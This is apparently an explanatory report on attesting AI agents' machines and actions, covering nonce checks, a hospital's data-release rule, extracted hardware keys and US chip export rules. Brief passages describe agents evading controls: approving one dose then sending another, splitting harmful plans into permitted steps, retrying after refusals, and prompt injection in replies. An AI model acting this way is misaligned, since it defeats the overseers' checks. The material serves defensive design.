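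| What the checker received | Which check failed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A quote from the approved state, with a fresh nonce | None | Attested |
| A quote made after a different value had gone into the model's register | Comparison with the reference values | Contested |
| The first quote again, in answer to a new nonce | Nonce | Expired |
| The first quote, presented with a forged outcome | Hash of the outcome | Rejected |

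Sokolov assesses permission separately, classing an action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The most important combination is an authorised action from a contested machine, because an auditor who saw only the record would find nothing wrong with the action. The experiment didn't test permission, since its only record counted as authorised throughout.

The experiment shows that the checks can work together, but not that any machine was trustworthy. The TPM was emulated in software, so whoever controlled the workstation could copy its signing key. The model's register held a labelled value instead of the hash of a real model file. Sokolov tested only one way for evidence to expire, the replayed quote, and did not test lapsed certificates.

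A hardware TPM would protect the key, but it would still sign any qualifying data it received, so an operator who could send it commands could have it sign the hash of a false record. The hospital therefore needs to include the program that writes the record in the measured software and prevent any other program from requesting a quote. Even then, the recorded outcome is only as reliable as the information that program receives. If the pharmacy's server replies "order accepted" and then loses the order, the evidence will still show the order as accepted.

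Random choices by the model don't weaken the binding, because it covers the outcome and not the calculation.

### A verifier that ignored the nonce

Sokolov's checker was a stand-in for a full verifier. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) replaced it with Veraison, an open-source verifier built on the RFC 9334 architecture, but still used an emulated TPM. This time the hash of the outcome went into a register, with only the nonce in the qualifying data. Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected both a quote with a different outcome and one in which Sokolov had changed a single byte.

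Veraison, however, had no equivalent of the "expired" verdict. Its code for this type of TPM evidence checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison had sent, so an old quote would have passed. The omission was easy to miss because Veraison copies the current nonce into its signed result, which suggests that the nonce was checked. Sokolov found the same omission in Veraison's other TPM scheme but not in three schemes for other hardware, including SEV-SNP.

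The repair takes two small changes, making the quote's nonce available to the policy and adding a policy that compares it with the expected nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a later one. In July 2026 a Veraison contributor proposed the first change, along with tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The proposal didn't include Sokolov's comparison policy. A hospital can test any verifier for this fault by sending it an old quote.

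Putting the outcome in a register also creates a practical difficulty, because Veraison compares registers with reference values supplied in advance. The outcome was already fixed in Sokolov's case, so Sokolov could supply the right value, but nobody can do that for an outcome the agent hasn't produced yet. Qualifying data suits an agent better, since the checker can calculate the expected hash when the record arrives.

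### Hashing the request

A relying party can refuse an action only before it is taken, so the evidence it checks has to cover the request rather than the outcome. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, specifies separate hashes for the authority, the action and the outcome, so a machine can bind the authority and the action before the outcome exists. Each action also has an identifier that the relying party can accept only once.

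For an order of medicine, the hospital could use the fields like this:

1. The agent sends the hospital's server the complete order, with the drug, dose, patient, pharmacy and action identifier.
2. The server checks that nobody has used the identifier before and replies with a nonce.
3. The attested machine puts H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ permission ‖ order) in the free field of its report, where the public key is the one for its current connection.
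4. The verifier checks the report, and the hospital recalculates the hash from the order it received.
5. If the order satisfies the hospital's rule, the server marks the identifier as used and forwards that same order to the pharmacy.
6. When the pharmacy answers, the machine writes a second record with a hash of the outcome and a hash of the first record.

In step 5 the hospital forwards the order to the pharmacy itself. If it only sent the agent an approval, the agent could get an order for 5 mg approved and then send the pharmacy an order for 50 mg. Sokolov's draft therefore hashes the action at the point where the action can have an effect.

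Both sides have to hash exactly the same bytes, because "5 mg" and "5.0 mg" have unrelated hashes. Hashing also doesn't keep a short message secret. Someone who obtained the hash of an order and knew everything in it except the drug and dose could try every common combination until one matched. Sokolov's draft warns about this and lets whoever deploys the system choose whether to include a secret value in the hash.

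The single-use identifier stops the operator from reusing a March record in December to get a second delivery. The draft separates two checks: the verifier checks whether the evidence was fresh, and the hospital checks whether the verdict still applies to the action it is about to allow. In the draft's example, a person lets an agent pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. An order to pay a different supplier fails even if nothing is wrong with the machine.

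### Between the check and the action

An agent that receives a patient's file at 14:32 may work on it until 14:50, and the operator could add a new tool at 14:33. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) points out that an agent's models, tools and policies can change while its connection stays open, often without planned maintenance. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Frequent checks can narrow the gap, but *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) says they can't remove it entirely.

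The size of the problem depends on the action. An order takes effect at one moment, so the hospital can ask for evidence seconds beforehand, whereas a file stays useful to a thief for years after its release.

#### Short permissions and released keys

A permission that lasts five minutes limits how long an agent can use an outdated approval. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial system that issues credentials lasting minutes and also requires the agent to ask before each action. Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, is running the system in private pilots. The system checks a stop switch every time, so an administrator who withdraws permission at 14:33 blocks the agent's next action even if its credential hasn't expired. The check delays every action, and if the checking service goes down, the agent can't do anything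 that needs the service's approval.

The hospital can encrypt each file with a different key and have a key server release that key only to a machine that has passed attestation. The server can't take back a key once the machine has it, so it should release one file's key at a time. If a single key opened the whole archive, one mistaken approval would expose every record.

#### Evidence tied to a connection

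The hospital and the agent's machine would normally communicate over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS certificate shows whose server is at the other end, but not what software it is running. The IETF has formed a working group called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) to add attestation to TLS 1.3, the current version.

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose one design. The two ends of a TLS connection share secrets from which both can derive further values that no outsider can calculate. The attested machine computes

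binding value = H(public key ‖ value derived from the connection and the request)

and includes the result in its signed evidence. In a background check, the request carries the verifier's nonce. The hospital computes the same hash at its end, and evidence from any other connection will not match. It can repeat the check on an open connection, for instance just before the agent places an order, because each new request produces a new value.

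The design bans resuming an earlier TLS connection and sending data before the handshake finishes, because either could let data through before the machine has passed attestation. The binding value shows that the protected environment has the connection's private key, but someone else may have it too. The design can't enforce exclusive possession, so it relies on the measured software to generate the key inside that environment and never export it. The measurements also have to include the code that handles TLS.

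An earlier proposal to put attestation inside the TLS handshake turned out to allow relay attacks, in which a dishonest server passes off another machine's evidence as its own. Sardar and colleagues' design runs after the handshake, and researchers were still formally analyzing it in July 2026. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by late September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases. The protocol proposals were still individual drafts.

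A standard of this kind would assure the hospital that a request came from the attested machine. It would be less useful to an auditor, who couldn't recalculate the binding value a year later without the connection's secrets. For a lasting record, the signed evidence should also contain the hash of the action.

### An agent without credentials

An agent that has its own password for the pharmacy can skip all of these checks. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes giving such credentials to a separate service, the hub, and having the agent only collect the evidence the hub requires. The model comes from human institutions such as medicine, where a physician who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a verified patient record but doesn't have to explain every step of the diagnosis.

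The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent declares the action it wants. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of required statements.
2. The agent asks an independent service for each statement. The service checks one fact and signs the answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent delivers the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure that none are missing.
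4. The hub applies a written policy to the facts and refuses unless the policy permits the action. If it does, the hub either performs the action or issues a narrow token for it, and adds the decision to a log that reveals later changes.

Salfeld-Nebgen illustrates this with a proof-of-concept program and an agent that tries to prescribe a controlled drug. The statements come from the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences. The policy requires an adult patient, no dangerous interaction and a licence that covers this class of drug. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the policy also requires a signed receipt showing that the hub approved and carried out the release of the medical records. The same facts and policy always give the same decision, so an outsider can check the decision later.

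The hospital could add the verifier's verdict and the landmark's timing result to the list of statements. The hub's random identifier could serve as the nonce for the quote, and one policy would then cover both the patient and the machine. In Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, the signed statements contain the identifier but not the dose, so the hub has to store the exact order with the identifier. Otherwise, the agent could collect statements for one dose and submit an order for another.

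A valid signature from the drug-interaction service doesn't make its answer correct. The hub is also an attractive target, because an attacker who took it over could use its credentials without any statements. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy, and that the method is too slow for large volumes of routine work. Ordering a controlled drug probably justifies a few seconds of checking, but looking up the hospital's opening hours doesn't.

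### The hospital's rule

Return to the agent that asks for a patient's file. The hospital has approved two servers, one in Dublin and one in Frankfurt, and its written rule says:

The hospital releases the file only if (1) the agent's permission covers the file and the request's identifier is new, (2) the hardware and software measurements match the approved values, (3) the quote contains a hash of this request and a nonce that the hospital sent less than 60 seconds ago, and (4) the entire area where the machine could be is inside the EU. Otherwise, it refuses. If more than one machine qualifies, the hospital chooses the one whose grid has the lowest carbon intensity, ranking machines without energy evidence last.

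A machine must meet all four numbered conditions to qualify. Carbon intensity is a preference that only affects the choice between qualifying machines. If these were combined into a single trust score, a server's very clean power might offset its doubtful location.

| Case | Evidence at 14:32 | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | Frankfurt replies in 0.79 ms, so it is within 118 km of the landmark, and the border is 250 km away. The quote is 4 seconds old. | Release | The server logs the evidence with the request |
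| Area crosses a border | Dublin's fastest reply takes 0.62 ms, so it could be 93 km away. Northern Ireland is 75 km away. | Refuse this machine | The server tries Frankfurt |
| Stale quote | The quote contains a nonce from 14:28 | Refuse this quote | The server sends one new nonce |
| Energy evidence missing | The four hard conditions pass, but there is no carbon figure | Release if no better machine qualifies | The server logs the missing figure |

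The rule requires proof that the Dublin server is in the EU, and the distance bound doesn't provide it, though the server may well be in Dublin. Rerouting makes sense here because the doubt concerns one machine and another is available. The Frankfurt server has to pass every check with its own nonce, since none of the Dublin server's evidence applies to it.

A stale quote could come from a slow network or from an operator replaying old evidence. Sending a new nonce usually settles the question in a few seconds, because an honest operator's machine can return a fresh quote. The hospital should limit the number of attempts, since Oswal and Cadeddu warn that an agent may respond to a refusal by retrying repeatedly. A wrong model measurement is evidence of a discrepancy, so the server should block the machine and alert the security staff instead of requesting another quote.

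Missing energy evidence doesn't block the release, but the hospital should rank machines without it last. If the hospital assumed an average figure for them instead, operators with dirty power would have a reason to withhold their evidence.

If both servers fail and a doctor needs the file summarised urgently, the hospital can send the case to a person. That person shouldn't be able to waive the EU condition, because nobody can tell from an attestation quote where the server is. The doctor can read the file without the agent, which takes longer but doesn't send the data anywhere. Human review is more useful for questions the evidence doesn't cover, such as why an agent that normally opens ten files a day has asked for 400, even though all the requests might satisfy the rule.

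### When the agent delegates

Suppose the hospital's agent asks a second agent, run by an imaging company, to interpret a scan. The quote from Frankfurt does not cover the imaging company's machine. If the first agent forwarded the scan, the hospital's server could not apply its rule to that transfer. The measured software in Frankfurt should therefore block the transfer and require the second agent to request the scan from the hospital, with its own nonce, quote and location check.

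The second agent also needs a permission, which should be narrower than the first agent's.

| | Hospital's agent | Imaging company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One patient's full record | One scan from that record |
| Actions | Read files, order medicine | Read the scan |
| Location | EU | EU |
| Expires | 14:45 | 14:40 |
| May delegate | Once | No |

The hospital signs the permission for its agent. That agent then signs the permission for the imaging company's agent, using the key in its attested machine, and includes a hash of its own permission. When the request arrives, the hospital checks both signatures and confirms that the imaging company's agent was given only permissions that the hospital's agent could grant. If the hospital withdraws its agent's permission at 14:35, the imaging company's agent also fails its next check, even though its own permission has five minutes left.

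The two organisations may later disagree about what one asked the other to do. Mih (2026) notes in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, an individual Internet-Draft, that each side in such a dispute today relies on its own log. Mih proposes that the requesting organisation sign the action and its main terms, and that the performing organisation check the request against fixed limits before acting. If the hospital later denied ordering a second scan, the imaging company could produce the signed request.

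A signed receipt can show that the imaging company's agent read the right scan on an approved machine, but not that it interpreted the scan correctly. The agent's reply could also carry a prompt injection from a document the agent had read. The hospital's server should therefore apply its rule again to any order that results from the reply.

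## Physical access and trust in manufacturers

The hospital's rule relies on signed reports, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a report is true. The hospital also has to make four assumptions.

| The hospital assumes that | It is trusting | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Only genuine chips hold certified keys, and their firmware measures correctly | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | An ordinary computer can sign a convincing report |
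| The verifier checks every report and returns the true verdict | Whoever runs the verifier | A machine that failed can get a pass |
| The reference values are correct and current | The model's developer and the hardware makers | Software with a known flaw can get a pass |
| Nobody tampers with the machine | Whoever controls the building | Somebody can take keys or records from a machine that still passes |

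The hospital can run the verifier itself and keep the reference values up to date. When AMD (2026) released firmware fixes in May for flaws affecting SEV-SNP, for example, verifiers had to raise their minimum firmware version or keep accepting unpatched servers.

The last assumption is awkward because the operator often owns the machine. The hospital asks for evidence so that it doesn't have to trust the operator, but the evidence is reliable only if the operator doesn't tamper with the hardware.

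### Extracted keys and the chipmakers' response

Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and cheap equipment to obtain attestation keys from fully updated machines (*TEE.fail*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). Shen and Qin obtained the root key material of first-generation SEV-SNP processors using software alone (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026).

Anyone with such a key can sign a report about software that isn't running, and the signature will verify against the manufacturer's certificates. Requiring newer firmware doesn't help with the AMD processors, because the root material lets its holder sign as any firmware version. The hospital can refuse that generation of processors, but the physical problem is harder to avoid because it affects newer server processors from both Intel and AMD.

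Intel continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD cited the same exclusion as its reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement. Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to remain for the foreseeable future.

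AMD has occasionally done more than its policy requires. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes for a different attack that needed physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these fixes as an extra layer of defence. But when Shen and Qin reported that they could extract the root material, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed.

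Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. The chipmakers did publish their exclusion of physical attacks in advance. That exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose owner has a reputation to lose, but much less so for a reseller with a few servers in a rented room. Intel (2025) advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't contain that information.

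### Proof of Cloud, step by step

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol that produces a Proof of Cloud. This proof combines a report that can be traced to the chipmaker with a TPM quote that can be traced to the cloud provider. The provider certifies the endorsement keys of the TPMs in its data centres, so a quote from one of these TPMs shows that the TPM belongs to the provider.

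Simply asking for both documents isn't enough. A dishonest operator could run the confidential virtual machine in its own building and forward the TPM request to a server it rents in a real data centre. DCEA has to show that both came from the same machine. In the stricter version, for rented servers on which the operator installs its own hypervisor, the process is roughly this:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the program that provides virtual TPMs. It records the results in two registers of the physical TPM.
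2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The hospital sends a nonce. The confidential virtual machine requests a quote from the virtual TPM and a TDX quote from the processor, and both include the nonce.
4. The virtual machine also puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX report.
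5. The verifier follows one chain of certificates to Intel and the other to the cloud provider. It checks the nonces and the key's hash, and compares the virtual TPM's registers with those in the TDX quote.

If the operator installs an altered hypervisor, the register values change and the key stops working. If the operator forwards a quote from a server with a different key or different software, the comparison in the last step fails.

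Rezabek and colleagues point out that two servers running the same software have the same register values, so matching registers can't identify a machine. The provider's certificate identifies it. The link between the two quotes therefore seems to depend on the approved host software serving only virtual machines on its own server. The researchers' formal proof that an accepted pair of quotes must come from one machine assumes genuine, untampered hardware. Someone with a key extracted from another processor might be able to pair a forged TDX quote with a genuine TPM quote. The hospital should therefore also check that the processor belongs to the provider.

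#### What it costs and what the hospital learns

The researchers timed 500 runs of each operation.

| Operation | Virtual machine on Google Cloud | Server with a physical TPM |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| TDX quote | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparing the registers | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total, one after another | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

Rezabek and colleagues report a total of about 0.6 seconds, which is consistent with the first column. The second total is a rough estimate because the TDX time comes from a local server and both columns use the same comparison time. A server can also produce the two quotes at the same time. Either total meets the hospital's one-minute rule.

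The hospital learns that the machine belongs to a named provider and, in the stricter version, that its hypervisor is an approved one. The certificates for a virtual TPM often also include the cloud region. A region signed by the provider is better evidence than a reseller's label, and the hospital can compare it with the area a landmark server calculates. An operator that wants to keep these details private can run the comparison inside the virtual machine and release only a yes or no, but then the hospital would not learn the region.

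Of the five cloud companies the researchers surveyed, only Google offered the hardware for both versions. DCEA also doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, because AMD's reports lack registers that software can extend after launch.

#### The new trust in the provider

The hospital now has to trust the cloud provider to guard its buildings and to certify only TPMs inside them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. This is plausible for a large company with thousands of customers. In the simpler version of DCEA, the provider also runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the result also depends on the provider's software.

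The TPM can also fail. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists flaws from 2026 in widely shared code that could let an attacker with administrator rights falsify TPM attestations. If the TPM evidence can't be trusted, the hospital still has the ordinary TDX quote, with its usual limits.

### Endorsements from the machine's owner

Intel's own answer to the ownership question is simpler. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Each TDX quote already leads to an identifier for the machine. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the signed statement and, if they match, reports the owner's name to the hospital. Intel has released open-source programs that create and check these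 statements.

A key extracted from a processor in someone's home would fail this check, because no cloud provider would have endorsed that processor. The endorsement doesn't cover the hypervisor, but DCEA measures it, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest using both.

The hospital also has to decide whose endorsements to accept. A reseller could truthfully sign a statement that it owns its servers, but the hospital still would not know who can open them.

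An endorsement can also remain valid after it stops being true. Intel's program makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. If a provider sold a server after a year without resetting it, the buyer could present the provider's endorsement for another four. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which makes the old endorsement useless, but a dishonest buyer wouldn't perform one. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that a data centre's staff could also remove an endorsed machine and continue producing valid proofs elsewhere. With monthly endorsements, an outdated one would remain valid for weeks rather than years, provided that the owner checked its inventory before signing each one.

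### Seals and inspectors

A machine outside a large cloud has no cloud provider to vouch for it. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify a company's own servers by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. They compare this to Apple's programme for checking the hardware in its private cloud.

A tamper-evident seal marks a server that has been opened but doesn't prevent the opening, and a distant hospital can't see the mark. A sensor in the case could sign a fresh nonce together with a count of how many times the case has been opened. The sensor would need its own protected key and a battery to keep counting while the server was unplugged, and the hospital would have to treat a missing reply as an opened case. Legitimate repairs also break the seal, so an inspector has to examine the machine and reseal it afterward.

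Inspectors can also vouch for facts that a machine cannot measure. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of a router that can't detect its position in a cabinet or which electrical circuit supplies it. An auditor can check these facts in person and sign an endorsement of them, which a verifier can use like any other endorsement.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies separate from the DCEA project, is trying to do this for servers. According to zkVerify (2025), a member, the alliance keeps a public registry that matches hardware identifiers to verified facilities, and several members check and sign each entry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that only the lowest of three planned levels of verification was working. At that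 level, people confirm in person that a provider controls each processor, which takes too much labour for a large fleet. The higher levels would add DCEA's TPM evidence and continuous monitoring.

An inspection's results also become less reliable over time. An operator that knows the date of the next visit can open a server and close it again before then, so unannounced visits are more useful than scheduled ones.

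### Revoking a stolen key

Once a manufacturer learns that somebody has extracted a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes the service that supplies the certificates and revocation lists. The hospital's verifier needs a recent list, because a key whose certificate Intel revoked this morning will still pass a check against yesterday's list.

Revocation depends on somebody noticing that a key has been stolen. A signature made with a stolen key is identical to one made by the chip, and a thief who rarely uses the key may never be noticed. Revocation also works poorly when a whole generation of chips has the same flaw, because the manufacturer would have to revoke every honest owner's keys too.

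Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which the customer lists the individual processors it knows are in secure places and refuses all others. The hospital's operator has two servers, so the list would be short. A key stolen from any other processor would be useless, even if nobody had reported the theft. The list doesn't protect against a key stolen from a listed processor before that processor reached the secure site, which is a good reason to buy new hardware and reset it on arrival.

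### Evidence from separate sources

Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if one person can't falsify them all. Suppose two checks each have a 1% chance of accepting a false claim. If they fail independently, both accept it once in 10,000 cases. But if the same broken lock lets an intruder defeat both, they accept it once in 100 cases, as often as a single check would.

A TDX quote and a TPM quote are signed with different manufacturers' keys, but the chips sit in the same server, so anyone who steals the server has both. A landmark in another company's building is more independent, although a nearby computer with an extracted key could still impersonate the server unless a fingerprint check exposed the substitution.

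The hospital could also run the same task with two unrelated providers. According to the Ritual essay, this improves accuracy but weakens secrecy. If a calculation has one correct result, such as a dose based on a patient's weight, one honest provider is enough to expose a wrong answer from the other. But the patient's file could leak from either provider that receives it. The hospital should therefore use a second provider to check orders that need little personal data, and avoid sending whole records to both.

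### Three kinds of operator

How much the evidence is worth depends on who might want to falsify it and what they can reach.

| Evidence | Careless operator | Dishonest reseller | State that owns the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed CPU and GPU reports | Strong | Strong if the reseller only rents the server, weak if it can open it | Weak |
| Provider's TPM quote or ownership endorsement | Useful for finding a server in the wrong place | Strong if an independent provider owns the site | Weak, because the state can direct the provider |
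| Landmark timing | Strong | Strong while the key stays in the chip | Limits where the key is, if the state doesn't control the landmark |
| Seals and inspections | Useful for finding unrecorded repairs | Useful if visits are unannounced | Weak, because the state controls access |

A careless operator might load last month's model, leave debugging on or forget a firmware update. Nobody is trying to deceive the hospital, so an ordinary signed report will reveal the mistake. This is probably the most common case, and the extracted keys don't affect it.

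A dishonest reseller might want to save money by running a smaller model, or to sell patient data. If it rents servers from a large cloud company, its staff would have to get past that company's guards to reach the hardware. The Ritual essay calls such an attack "loud" because several people would have to know about it. A reseller that owns its servers can work on them in private for as long as it likes. The hospital should refuse to send records to such a reseller unless somebody independent controls the building.

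A state that owns the site can choose the guards, turn inspectors away and order the provider to sign an endorsement. It may not need to touch the server. The Ritual essay gives the example of national security letters, which are US government demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay also speculates that a state could compel a chipmaker to hand over keys, but cites no case of this happening.

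Protected hardware can still make such demands harder to carry out, because a provider can't easily hand over data it can't read. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That may deter a routine request, but it is less likely to stop a state with its own engineers and unlimited time with the machine.

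A failed check is still informative at a state-owned site, because a state trying to deceive the hospital would have no reason to forge a failure. A pass is little better evidence than the state's own assurance, so a hospital that won't accept that assurance should keep the records away from the site even if the check passes.

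## Laws and rules that could use attested facts

Unlike the hospital, which can turn away any machine it doesn't trust, a government has to write rules for machines it will never deal with directly. Few of the laws in force in December 2026 require signed evidence from hardware. Under most of them, a contract, an auditor's report or a company's own statement is enough.

| Rule or proposal | Fact needed | Who checks | Decision that follows | Status in December 2026 |
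|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Whether a smuggler has diverted an exported chip | Exporters and the US Commerce Department | Whether to investigate | Proposed |
| US remote-access rule | Who uses a data centre's chips, and how much computing power they get | Exporters and data centres, then the regulator | Whether the chips need an export licence | In force since 19 November |
| NVIDIA's requirement | Which chips a cloud company has, and where | The cloud company, for US audits | NVIDIA hasn't announced one | Announced, with no start date |
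| EU data protection and sector rules | Where personal data goes | The customer, auditors and regulators | Whether the operator may process the data | In force |
| EU AI Act | Energy used to develop a model | The EU's AI Office, on request | Whether the developer has met its duties | In force |
| Renewable chip licences | How much a chip has computed | The chip | Whether it keeps running | Proposed |
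| International agreements on AI | How many chips a state has, and what they compute | Inspectors from other states | Whether the state has kept its word | Proposed |

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers can route the chips through a permitted country. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make this easier to detect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has diverted the chip.

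The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are site inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chip that reveal its location. The Commerce Department would choose, and one option would be enough. A "company attestation" here is only a statement by the company. If the department accepted such statements, the law could take full effect without signed evidence from any chip.

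Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not for unannounced ones. An owner who knows the date could bring chips back for the day, or show the inspectors replicas, as US prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait, but the year is a maximum, so the department could act sooner.

In November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the committee that day. Lawmakers had been looking into China's access to US chips and Huang's relationship with a former executive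 of the company Megaspeed. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would require businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. If Congress keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December, the requirement would have to start by December 2027.

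The bill leaves open who would run the checks. CSET recommends independently run landmarks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. This would suit the bill well, because timing checks can cover many chips cheaply and inspectors can then visit the few that fail.

### The US remote-access rule

A company in Shanghai can remotely use a chip in Indonesia, and for years this was legal. BIS, the US export-control agency, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS narrowed that position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

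*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains when the rule requires a licence. An exporter needs one if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for local customers may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese customer.

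"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP

It therefore takes 334 B200s to cross the threshold. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If they were B200s, their total would have been around 83 million TPP, about seven times the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so 200 B200s at one site and 150 at a linked site would also exceed the threshold.

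The exporter can't decide any of these cases with a location check. It needs to know the customer's headquarters, parent company and the number of chips the customer can use. The first two facts come from company registers and "know your customer" checks, in which a business confirms a buyer's identity. Attestation could help with the third, though the rule doesn't require it. If each protected machine signed its chip's identifier together with the customer's credential, an auditor could add up the chips each customer had used, even across several contracts.

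US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a data centre can't escape the rule by not asking about its customers. But it can still make an honest mistake if a shell company in Singapore hides its parent well. BIS relied on similar checks in January 2026, when it published conditions in the Federal Register for certain chip sales to China. The buyer had to use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. In both cases the evidence comes mainly from companies that earn money from the sale or the rental.

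Existing data centres that serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. The rule still controls where chips go as well as who uses them. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some companies with US headquarters.

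The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export classification for model weights. A hash of the weights would have been useful evidence under that classification. The new remote-access control depends on the chips and the customer, so a data centre can be in breach regardless of which model the customer runs.

### NVIDIA's condition for cloud companies

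On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA will also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery and apply the remote-access rule worldwide.

This is a seller's condition, not a law. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA hasn't said when the condition takes effect, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. NVIDIA also hasn't said whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit. The consequence of refusing will probably be commercial, since a company that wants the next shipment has a strong reason to install the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool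 if that helped customers get approval to buy.

The tool can't show who rents the chips, so the remote-access rule is still needed. NVIDIA supports legislation to give it a firmer legal basis. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former White House official as saying that the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access.

### From a chip's owner to an agent's action

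These US rules concern the companies that sell, own or rent chips. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), companies headquartered in China and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents need a licence to receive advanced chips, even at sites outside China, regardless of what the chips do.

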